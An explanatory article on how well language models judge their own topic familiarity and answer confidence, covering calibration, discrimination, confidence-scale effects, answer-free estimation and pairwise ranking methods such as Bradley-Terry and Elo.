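# How well language models judge their own familiarity with topics: confidence scores, rankings and knowledge gaps

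## What does it mean for a language model to know a topic, and how can self-assessment be checked?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. Training stores information about history, medicine, football and many other subjects in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model learns some subjects better than others because much more has been written about them. Researchers therefore ask models to assess themselves, either by scoring how well they know a topic or by choosing which of several topics they know better. These self-assessments are useful only if they match how well the model can answer questions on those topics.

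A chatbot might explain photosynthesis and name a computer scientist's doctoral dissertation in the same fluent, assured prose, so a student couldn't tell from the tone which topic it knew better. According to OpenAI's article *why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, all of them wrong. Kalai co-wrote the company's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which describes a similar test of the open model DeepSeek-V3. The prompt asked for Kalai's birthday only if the model knew it. In the three attempts listed in the paper, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

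### Familiarity, confidence and accuracy

Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its trained weights, without searching the web or reading supplied documents. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for what it calls parametric memory. This distinction matters because a chatbot with a search tool can find a dissertation title that isn't stored in its weights. Topic familiarity is how much correct, specific parametric knowledge a model has of a topic. A model that can produce only the fact that Kalai is a computer scientist has almost no familiarity with Kalai, because the student's question already included that fact.

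Researchers disagree about what counts as knowing even a single fact. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a language model, and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred different definitions. The field's usual test is loose, because it gives a model credit for completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" even though the same model may write "Hamburg" when the sentence is reversed.

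Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a stricter definition, under which a model knows a fact only if it answers each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two of the questions follow the direction of the source text and two reverse it. A model fails if it can say where Oasis played its first gig but cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They separately count a fact as *encoded* if the model can produce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the test facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without "thinking", the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Across the study, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found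 that reasoning lets models recall answers that they otherwise effectively cannot.

A model can also have knowledge that does not appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method puts the right answer higher. For 9% of its roughly 1,700 questions, a classifier using the model's internal states scored the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Such knowledge does not help a student, who sees only what the model writes. That output depends on the wording of the question and on whether thinking is switched on, so a fair check of a self-assessment has to hold both fixed.

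Familiarity is a property of a model and a topic. Confidence applies to a single answer and is the probability of being right that the model states or that a researcher infers from its outputs. The two can differ without any fault in the model. A model that knows a lot about the French Revolution may rightly be unsure how many people died on a given day, and a model that has never encountered a place name may rightly be sure that the place is not on the Moon. Accuracy on a single question is weaker evidence of what a model knows than either familiarity or confidence. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, and a blind answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A model may also recognise a person through one fact but not know the one being tested.

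### Judging before the answer and after it

A model can assess itself before or after it answers a question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) first showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a question and asked for the chance of solving it, from 0 to 100%, with the instruction "Do not solve it at all". Each model then answered in a separate step. Finally, Kale showed each model the question again with its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same three steps.

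The before-answering estimate is often called a "feeling of knowing", a term from the psychology of memory. Kale calls the after-answering estimate a "judgement of learning". *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains that in humans this term means a prediction of one's own future memory performance, so Kale's use of it can mislead and the plain names are safer.

The estimate made before answering rests only on the question, while the one made afterwards can also draw on what the model wrote, including any visible confusion in its working. A rating of a whole topic is always made before answering, because there is no answer yet to inspect, and it has to predict many answers at once. It can also be wrong in two directions, which *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls "illusion" and "omission". An illusion is a judgement that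 the model can answer when its answer is wrong, and an omission is a judgement that it cannot when its answer would have been right.

Instructing a model to judge its ability before attempting a problem does not ensure that it will. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could handle various problems before attempting them. On mathematics, models trained to reason tried to solve the problem in their thinking text and based their reply on how that went, so they were judging an attempt they had already made.

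### Four yardsticks

The most direct way to check a model's self-assessment is to compare it with the model's accuracy on many questions about the topic. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models about each fact in Arabic and in English, drawing eight answers each time. They labelled a fact *known* if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, *weak* if at least 25% but fewer than 75% were, and *unknown* otherwise. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown.

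Repeated sampling matters more for topics a model half-knows than for those it doesn't know. When Aijaz and colleagues sampled new answers, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels stayed the same, compared with only 59.6% of the "weak" ones. They interpret the unknown items as missing knowledge because 91 to 98% of them never produced a correct answer in eight tries. Calderon and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, because a plain question lacks the leading passage that can help a model recall a stored fact. Aijaz and colleagues point out that the gap is real for practical purposes whether the fact is missing or just not recalled.

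Verified recognition is a broader test of whether a model has any real, specific knowledge of a person or thing. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, gave 36 models a name with a short description, asked for whatever they knew, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise it. A separate model then graded each reply against a reference text, giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed or worked out from the description. Because the question is open, a model is not penalised for missing one arbitrary detail. As a control, Li and Shi also tested invented people and artefacts, which scored 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented papers reached 0.06, since a descriptive title makes it easier to guess correctly. The published score is an average over all 36 models, so checking one model's self-assessment requires the verdicts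 on that model's replies. Each verdict is also only yes or no, so a model gets the same credit for recalling one fact as for recalling many.

The strict grading is necessary because a fluent description is weak evidence that a model knows a topic. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses more than 60,000 terms and names that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", each with no match in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters treated 33.4% of them as real when asked what they meant, and 16.2% when asked whether they existed.

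Expert ratings are human specialists' estimates of how well a language model knows a topic. A specialist can consider things that a short quiz misses, such as whether a method would work in a laboratory as the model describes it. But the rating is still a belief about the model, based on whatever experience the specialist has had. Web-popularity signals are counts, such as search hits or page views, used as a proxy for how much text on a topic went into training. They are easy to collect and need no specialist, but they measure a topic's popularity on the web rather than the model's knowledge of it. *Have (A)I Seen this Before?* (Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues, 2026) compares self-assessments with both measures on 15 topics and calls them "external estimates" of model knowledge.

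Search hits and expert ratings are "external" measures because they don't automatically change when the model changes. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, answer accuracy rose by 2 to 12 percentage points. A recognition test on the new material would also reflect such a change, but the number of search hits would stay the same, and so would an expert's rating unless the expert tried the new model. Agreement with experts or the web can therefore support a model's self-assessment, but a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

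### Calibration, discrimination and selective answering

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. In the example of Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, someone who reports 75% confidence over many questions is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. A model whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence runs below it is underconfident. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

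ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. Researchers mostly measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 70%, and two wrong ones have 85 and 60%. The right answer has higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. AUROC averages 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random, and is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

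The two measures can give very different results. In Kale's before-answering results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.767 on logic puzzles with a calibration error of 0.341, so its confidence scores ranked the questions usefully but were far from its actual accuracy. On trivia questions, its calibration error was only 0.071, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.656. Discrimination can also get worse as a model learns more. Fu and colleagues' extra training raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of the before-answering judgement in six. In one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to chance.

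Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean the ordering of answers, which is called discrimination above. AUROC can also mislead because, as Steyvers and Peters point out, it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. A stronger model may therefore appear to have better self-knowledge only because it gets more questions right.

In selective answering, a model answers only when its confidence clears some threshold. The main score of AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, takes this into account by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving no penalty for declining. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. If it answers everything and gets 60 right, it scores 20. If it declines 30 questions, 25 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 55 right and 15 wrong and scores 40. Its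 accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 79%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate accuracy figure, which divides right answers by all questions, including declined ones. That figure would fall from 60% to 55%.

Under that rule, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right exceeds one half, so a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and acts on it never declines. A model with good discrimination can identify which answers to drop first, but to find where the chance of being right falls to one half, it needs either calibrated confidence or a threshold set from graded answers.

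### Comparing two orderings

When the self-assessment is a ranking of topics, the standard measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. With *n* topics, and *d* the difference between a topic's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Here an expert and a model each rank five topics, with 1 for the topic the model knows best:

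| Topic | Expert's rank | Model's rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high because the model only swapped two pairs of neighbouring topics. But five topics have only 120 possible orders, and 8 of them give 0.8 or more, so a random order would score at least that high about one time in fifteen.

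Scores out of 5 can lose most of this ordering. Suppose the model gives the same five topics 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. Six of the ten pairs of topics are then tied. The other four pairs all involve topic C, and the scores match the expert's order on two (C above D and E) and reverse it on two (C above A and B). The short formula is not exact when there are ties. The general method gives tied topics their average rank, here 3.5, and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks, which is 0. If the only 5 had gone to topic A, the expert's top-ranked topic, ρ would still be only 0.71.

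A model can rank topics perfectly by how well it knows them and still be overconfident about every one. For example, a model might answer 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20% of questions correctly on topics A to E, while stating its confidence as 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90%. The two orders match exactly, so ρ is 1, but confidence exceeds accuracy on every topic, by 54 points on average. A tutor could use the ranking to decide that topic E needs checking first, but a student who trusted the 98% on topic A would get a wrong answer two times in five.

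## What do models say when asked to score their own confidence?

The simplest way to get a self-assessment is to give the model a topic or question and ask for a score, either as a number or as a label such as "likely". The scores are usually too high. They also change with prompt details unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as the range of the scale or whose answer the model appears to be judging.

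### Writing the prompt and reading the reply

Deshpande and colleagues asked models to score topics directly, on scales such as 1 to 5. A prompt of that kind could read:

> How well do you know the causes of the French Revolution? Reply with one whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 means you know almost nothing specific and 5 means you could answer detailed questions correctly.

When the score concerns a single answer, researchers often ask for both at once. The next example follows the pattern that Dai and Wang (2026) used in *Beyond 0–100*, a study of confidence scales:

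> Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? Give your answer on one line. On the next, say how sure you are that it is right, as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 20 (complete certainty).

A score of 15 out of 20 for the Boardwalk answer can be read as a 75% chance that the answer is right. A score of 4 out of 5 for the French Revolution can't be read as a definite prediction unless the researcher defines what a 4 means, for instance that the model would get 80% of a certain set of questions right.

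Some prompts ask for confidence as a probability between 0 and 1, some as a percentage, and some in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. Its prompt includes the question and the answer the model gave earlier, and forbids reasoning or explanation. Other prompts, like the Boardwalk one, ask for the answer and score in the same reply, and a few ask for the score before the model answers.

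A short program then picks the number out of the reply and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

A 15 on the 0-to-20 scale and a 4 on the 1-to-5 scale both become 0.75 on a 0-to-1 scale, although a model might not use the two original scales in the same way. Dai and Wang discarded replies that broke the format. In their pilot runs, when they did not require a whole number, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

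Researchers who can see a model's word probabilities can also use a method called P(True). They ask the model whether an answer is true and use the probability it gives to the word "true" as its confidence score. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, which is one reason written scores are widely used.

### Models use only a few of the numbers

Studies have long found that models give overconfident scores. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that models in studies up to 2024 mostly gave scores between 80 and 100%. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case from a test in which older chatbots had to identify hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 right. It averaged less than one, but afterwards estimated that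 it had got 14.4 right.

Dai and Wang studied how six more recent models use the confidence scale. The models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects), 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They rated their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common scores made up 78.2 to 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of the answers with that score were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68.4% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were right.

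Models also favor round numbers when they score in decimals. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models that scored machine translations could choose any value between 0 and 1 but used only multiples of 0.1.

Clustering makes calibration harder to measure, because the expected calibration error depends on how researchers sort the scores into bins. For the same GPT-5.2 replies on MMLU, the error was 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

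Dai and Wang then tried five scales, which ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They compared the scales using meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether a model tends to give high or low confidence scores. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, a measure of task performance, gives the M-ratio, which Liu and colleagues describe as metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence scores capture all the information available from task performance.

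| Model | Commonest score, 0–100 scale | Share of replies | M-ratio, 0–5 | M-ratio, 0–20 | M-ratio, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

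All six models did best on the 0-to-20 scale and worst on 0 to 5. So did a seventh, smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which went from 0.71 on the 0-to-100 scale to 0.79 on 0 to 20. The gain stayed the same when Dai and Wang made two models' replies more random and changed the wording for GPT-5.2. People, by contrast, tend to do best with five to seven categories.

Even on a scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 possible scores are multiples of five, at least 58% of every model's replies were multiples of five. Up to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, the models kept their scores near the top and every model's M-ratio fell, with GPT-5.2's dropping from 0.92 to 0.69. Dai and Wang's explanation is that models tend to produce numbers that are common in their training text.

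The evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for the 0-to-20 scale. Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence scores, whereas d′ normally comes from performance on the task. Some of their figures also conflict. By their figures, Gemini gave 68.4% of its answers the top score and got 79% of those right, and its overall accuracy was 78%. About two-thirds of its wrong answers must therefore have had the top score too. Its AUROC could then hardly be above 0.6, but the paper reports 0.79. A 0-to-20 scale is easy to try, but the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

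### An answer that looks like the model's own

Chat programs label each passage of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* to test whether models favour their own answers. They placed a proposed answer to an MMLU question in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers were wrong, and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them.

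Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with a written percentage and 26.8 with seven labels from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models; with a written percentage, it was 35.4 points for Qwen3-30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

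Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers came from the user, the average total was closer to 100% but still much too high, at between about 135% and 243%.

The percentage prompt also differed slightly in wording, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position in the conversation may not account for the whole gap. This hardly matters in practice, because the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose changes both the wording and the position. They copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. This reduced calibration error by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average. It did less to show which answers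 were wrong, and when the researchers plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers, they generally saw no clear distinction.

### Commitment more than correctness

If a model's confidence rises merely because an answer looks like its own, the score may partly measure how firmly the model will stand by that answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this idea in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answered a question and then, in a separate step, gave its confidence. It had not yet been told that another task would follow. Kumaran then showed the model its answer again and let it either commit to the answer, which would be shown to a fictitious user, or say "I don't know".

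The experiment covered eight models and four sets of questions, from short factual questions to expert-level problems. Kumaran measured how well the confidence score predicted the later choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right, using AUROC for both, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, written confidence predicted correctness only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, gave a score of 100 on more than 98% of the questions from one test.

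Kumaran tested whether written confidence is only an imprecise estimate of being right. Such an estimate could predict a model's choice to commit to an answer better than it predicts correctness, because the model might commit whenever the estimate is above some cut-off. He therefore used a second measure, the probability that the model had given to its chosen option when it answered. In the four non-reasoning models, this predicted correctness better than written confidence did, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80. He then removed from the written scores whatever they shared with these probabilities. If written confidence were only an imprecise estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. It still predicted the model's choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for the labelled scale, but not whether the answer was right, where the median was 0.49.

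That argument depends on how well the option probabilities represent the model's evidence. They work less well for models that reason before answering, because the uncertainty is spread over a long text. Kumaran could compare option probabilities with written confidence in 7 combinations involving reasoning models, and written confidence was the better guide to correctness in 4 of them. However, the difference between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was just as large in these models, with a median of 0.16.

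Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal state right after it answered, before it saw the choice. A simple classifier could predict from that state whether the model would commit, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was only about 0.66.

A high score is a fairly good sign that the model would give a user the same answer, and a weaker sign that the answer is true. The two are related, since in every combination of model and question set, models declined more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

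A model that scores its own confidence poorly may still have a useful sense of what it knows. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests for this without asking for a score. Models play a game in which they either answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose ability they have observed, so they do better if they can tell which questions they are likely to get wrong. Newer leading models were increasingly able to assess and use their own confidence in this way. Liu and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how well models judge themselves. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers measure.

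### Asking before there is an answer

One way to keep a model's answer from inflating its confidence score is to ask for the score first. Xu and colleagues call this answer-free confidence estimation. They show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, then ask it to answer them in a separate prompt. Because the method gives one estimate for a group of questions, it is more like a topic score than most alternatives.

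They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, all from 2024, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks the model to answer ten questions and estimate its number of right answers in the same reply. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, separating the two steps reduced the calibration error from 24.7 to 14.5 percentage points for Llama, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The paper's summary column has the averages for Claude and GPT-4o the wrong way round.)

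The improvement was largest on hard questions. On easy ones, the method could make a model too cautious. Llama answered about 90% of the college biology questions correctly, but its calibration error rose from 5.0 to 17.1 points when it gave the estimate separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 87% confidence and 31% accuracy when it gave an answer and a score together. With answer-free estimation, it was too cautious, averaging 25% confidence and 36% accuracy. The paper reports a calibration error of 6 points for this second result, which must be a mistake, since the error can't be smaller than the 11-point difference between the averages.

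Xu and colleagues also gave the models roles to play, which changed their confidence but left accuracy about the same. The models gave higher estimates for an expert than for a layman. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the confidence prompt described a person called A with the given expertise and asked how many questions A could answer, and it is reasonable to expect more of an expert.

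The tests with race, gender and age are cleaner because the prompt told the model that it was, for example, a woman of a certain age and asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Llama and Claude underestimated their accuracy in all of these roles, and did so more when playing a woman than a man. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. Giving the model a character may therefore change its confidence score without changing what it can answer, so leaving the character out is safer when asking for a self-assessment.

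### Asking for several answers

Another remedy is to make the model consider alternative answers. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked five models for three candidate answers to each SimpleQA question, with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one. They compared this method with three others: asking for one answer and a score together, asking for the score in a second step, and combining three candidates with a second step.

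Their measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), punishes confident mistakes. It imagines users who each answer only when the model's confidence *s* reaches their own threshold, and for whom a mistake costs more the higher that threshold is. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a simple rule:

- a right answer earns *s*
- a wrong answer earns *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.19 at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

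| Model | Answer and score together | Score in a second step | Three candidates | Three candidates and a second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3-Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Asking for three candidate answers gave the best result for every model and needs only one reply. A second look at the answer helped GPT-4o-mini a lot but Phi-4 hardly at all, and adding it to the three candidates made results worse for all five models. Still, every score in the table is below 0, the score a model would get by reporting no confidence in anything.

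The improvement came from lower confidence scores, not from better detection of wrong answers. Accuracy hardly changed between methods, and neither did a measure of how well the confidence scores ranked the answers.

Wu and colleagues found the same limit when they corrected the scores afterwards. They graded 1,000 answers and used them to replace each raw score with the accuracy observed at about that score, without ever giving a higher raw score a lower corrected one. The calibration error of the five models fell from between 61 and 89 points to between 1.5 and 6. For GPT-oss-120B, 50 graded answers worked almost as well. But the BAS rose only to about 0, or 0.026 at best. The correction removed most of the overconfidence, but the scores still identified few answers worth giving.

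Xu and colleagues also tested both methods on their science questions. Average calibration errors were about 16 to 22 points with several candidates and 13 to 15 with answer-free estimation. They used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Scoring a whole topic

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores for answers or for small groups of questions. A topic score avoids some of the difficulties because the model has not yet given an answer that might bias its score. That advantage may disappear if a student asks for the score after the chatbot has written a page about the topic, since that page is then part of the conversation. It is safer to ask in a new conversation.

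Clustered scores could be a bigger problem for topics than for answers, because topic prompts often allow only five scores. If a model rated 12 of the 15 topics that Deshpande and colleagues used as 4 and the other three as 5, then 69 of the 105 pairs of topics would be tied. A 0-to-20 scale allows more scores, but Dai and Wang tested it only on answers.

It also helps to ask for a score that someone can check. A teacher could ask a model how many of ten exam questions on the French Revolution it would get right, rather than how well it knows the topic, and then grade its answers to ten. The models in Xu and colleagues' study saw the actual questions before making their estimates, so the method might work less well when a model has only the topic's name. Grading a few dozen questions across several topics would show how many the model usually gets right when it predicts 4 or 8. Without those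 graded questions, a student can't tell from a 4 out of 5 for the French Revolution how often the model will be wrong about it.

A confidence score alone can still give some information about the order of topics. In Deshpande and colleagues' comparison, models generally gave higher scores to topics that the experts rated higher, though the models' rankings of the same topics matched the experts' ratings more closely.

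## Do pairwise comparisons work better than scores?

A pairwise comparison avoids tied scores by showing the model two items and asking which it knows better, or which it is more confident about. Researchers can then combine many of these choices into a ranking. In most tests so far, comparisons have ordered a model's answers somewhat better than its scores did, but the gain varies a lot between models. The gain is also less certain for whole topics, because the models in the main test compared questions they had already answered.

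### The human evidence

The idea comes from psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, which turns choices between pairs into measurements. Suppose someone lifts two weights and says which is heavier. Thurstone assumed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies a little from one lift to the next, and that people name whichever weight feels heavier at that moment. In his simplest version, Case 5, the feeling varies by the same amount for every item and independently between items, which gives

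P(i beats j) = Φ((mᵢ − mⱼ) / (σ√2))

Here *m* is an item's average felt heaviness, σ is the size of the variation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are one σ apart, the heavier weight is judged heavier in 76% of comparisons. A researcher can calculate the gap from that percentage, so nobody has to give a number for how heavy a weight feels.

Psychologists have since applied the same approach to confidence. In the study *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people looked for a small target in two displays, reported whether it was present in each, and then chose the display they felt surer about, so they didn't have to decide what "80% sure" means. Another advantage, according to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, is that a habit of picking the first option doesn't bias the results if the order of the two options is random.

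Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, but they don't make the underlying feeling of confidence accurate. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* describes experiments that distorted what people perceived, for example by first showing them an image that produced an after-effect. People's confidence then matched their distorted reports rather than the actual stimulus.

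*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence that comparing can be more accurate. The researchers ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Some people estimated a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and others chose the larger of two. The researchers converted the estimates into choices, counting a tie as half an error. Direct choices had fewer errors in all seven experiments. The difference was largest for city distances, where 17% of direct choices were wrong, compared with 46% of the choices derived from estimates. It was smallest for product slogans, at 29% and 31%, but slogans have no right answer, so these figures measure how often people disagreed. Choosing was also faster in every experiment, perhaps partly because one choice covers two items.

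Asking for a choice directly worked better than asking for two scores, which is surprising because anyone can turn two scores into a choice. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that people don't compare two items by scoring each and checking which score is higher. But a choice has only two outcomes, so it carries less information than a number. In a mathematical analysis, they found that comparisons give better final estimates only when the error in each choice is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before deciding.

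Teachers and examiners also use comparisons to grade essays, where the evidence is more disputed. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) object that supporters cite little beyond Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming, for the claim that people are better at comparing than scoring. Thurstone worked with things that people can judge almost instantly, such as handwriting samples, and thought Case 5 suitable for "rather coarse scaling". Laming argued that all judgments are comparisons, but said they are "little better than ordinal". With long essays, a judge may have to remember the first while reading the second. Rankings from 16 comparative judgement exercises had high reliability, from 0.73 to 0.99, but Kelly and colleagues cite research suggesting that the usual measure is inflated. Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in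 *The validity of comparative judgement* with a summary of validity and reliability findings from Jones's research on the method.

The evidence from people is fairly good for quick judgments of simple things and weaker for judgments of complicated ones, such as an essay or how well someone knows the French Revolution. It also can't show whether a language model will behave the same way.

### Turning choices into a ranking

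To rank topics, a researcher picks pairs, puts each pair to the model, records the winner and loser, and combines the results. A prompt could read:

> Which of these topics do you know better: (1) the causes of the French Revolution, or (2) photosynthesis? Reply with 1 or 2 only.

The last step, rank aggregation, can be as simple as counting each topic's wins. That works well when the model has compared every pair of topics. If it has compared only some of the pairs, a topic may have many wins just because the model compared it with obscure ones.

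The Bradley-Terry model allows for the strength of the opposition. It gives each item a strength *s*, and

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose topics A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A should beat B in 4/(4+2) of comparisons, or 67%. B should beat C in 2/3, also 67%, and A should beat C in 4/5, or 80%. In practice, the researcher starts with the results, and a program looks for the strengths that make them most likely. If A beat B in 10 of 15 comparisons, B beat C in 10 of 15 and A beat C in 12 of 15, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 would fit exactly. So would 8, 4 and 2, because only the ratios matter. A topic that never lost would get an infinite strength, so programs usually include a small penalty for extreme values.

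Elo rating, which comes from chess, works through the results one at a time. Every item starts with the same rating, usually 1,000. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected:

expected chance of the win = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's rating − winner's rating) / 400))

points taken = K × (1 − expected chance of the win)

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, applied these methods to language models' confidence, also with a default K of 400. If two topics rated 1,000 are compared, each has an expected 0.5 chance of winning, so the winner gains 200 points from the loser, making the ratings 1,200 and 800. If the lower-rated topic then won a second comparison, it would gain 364 points, because its expected chance of winning was only 1 in 11.

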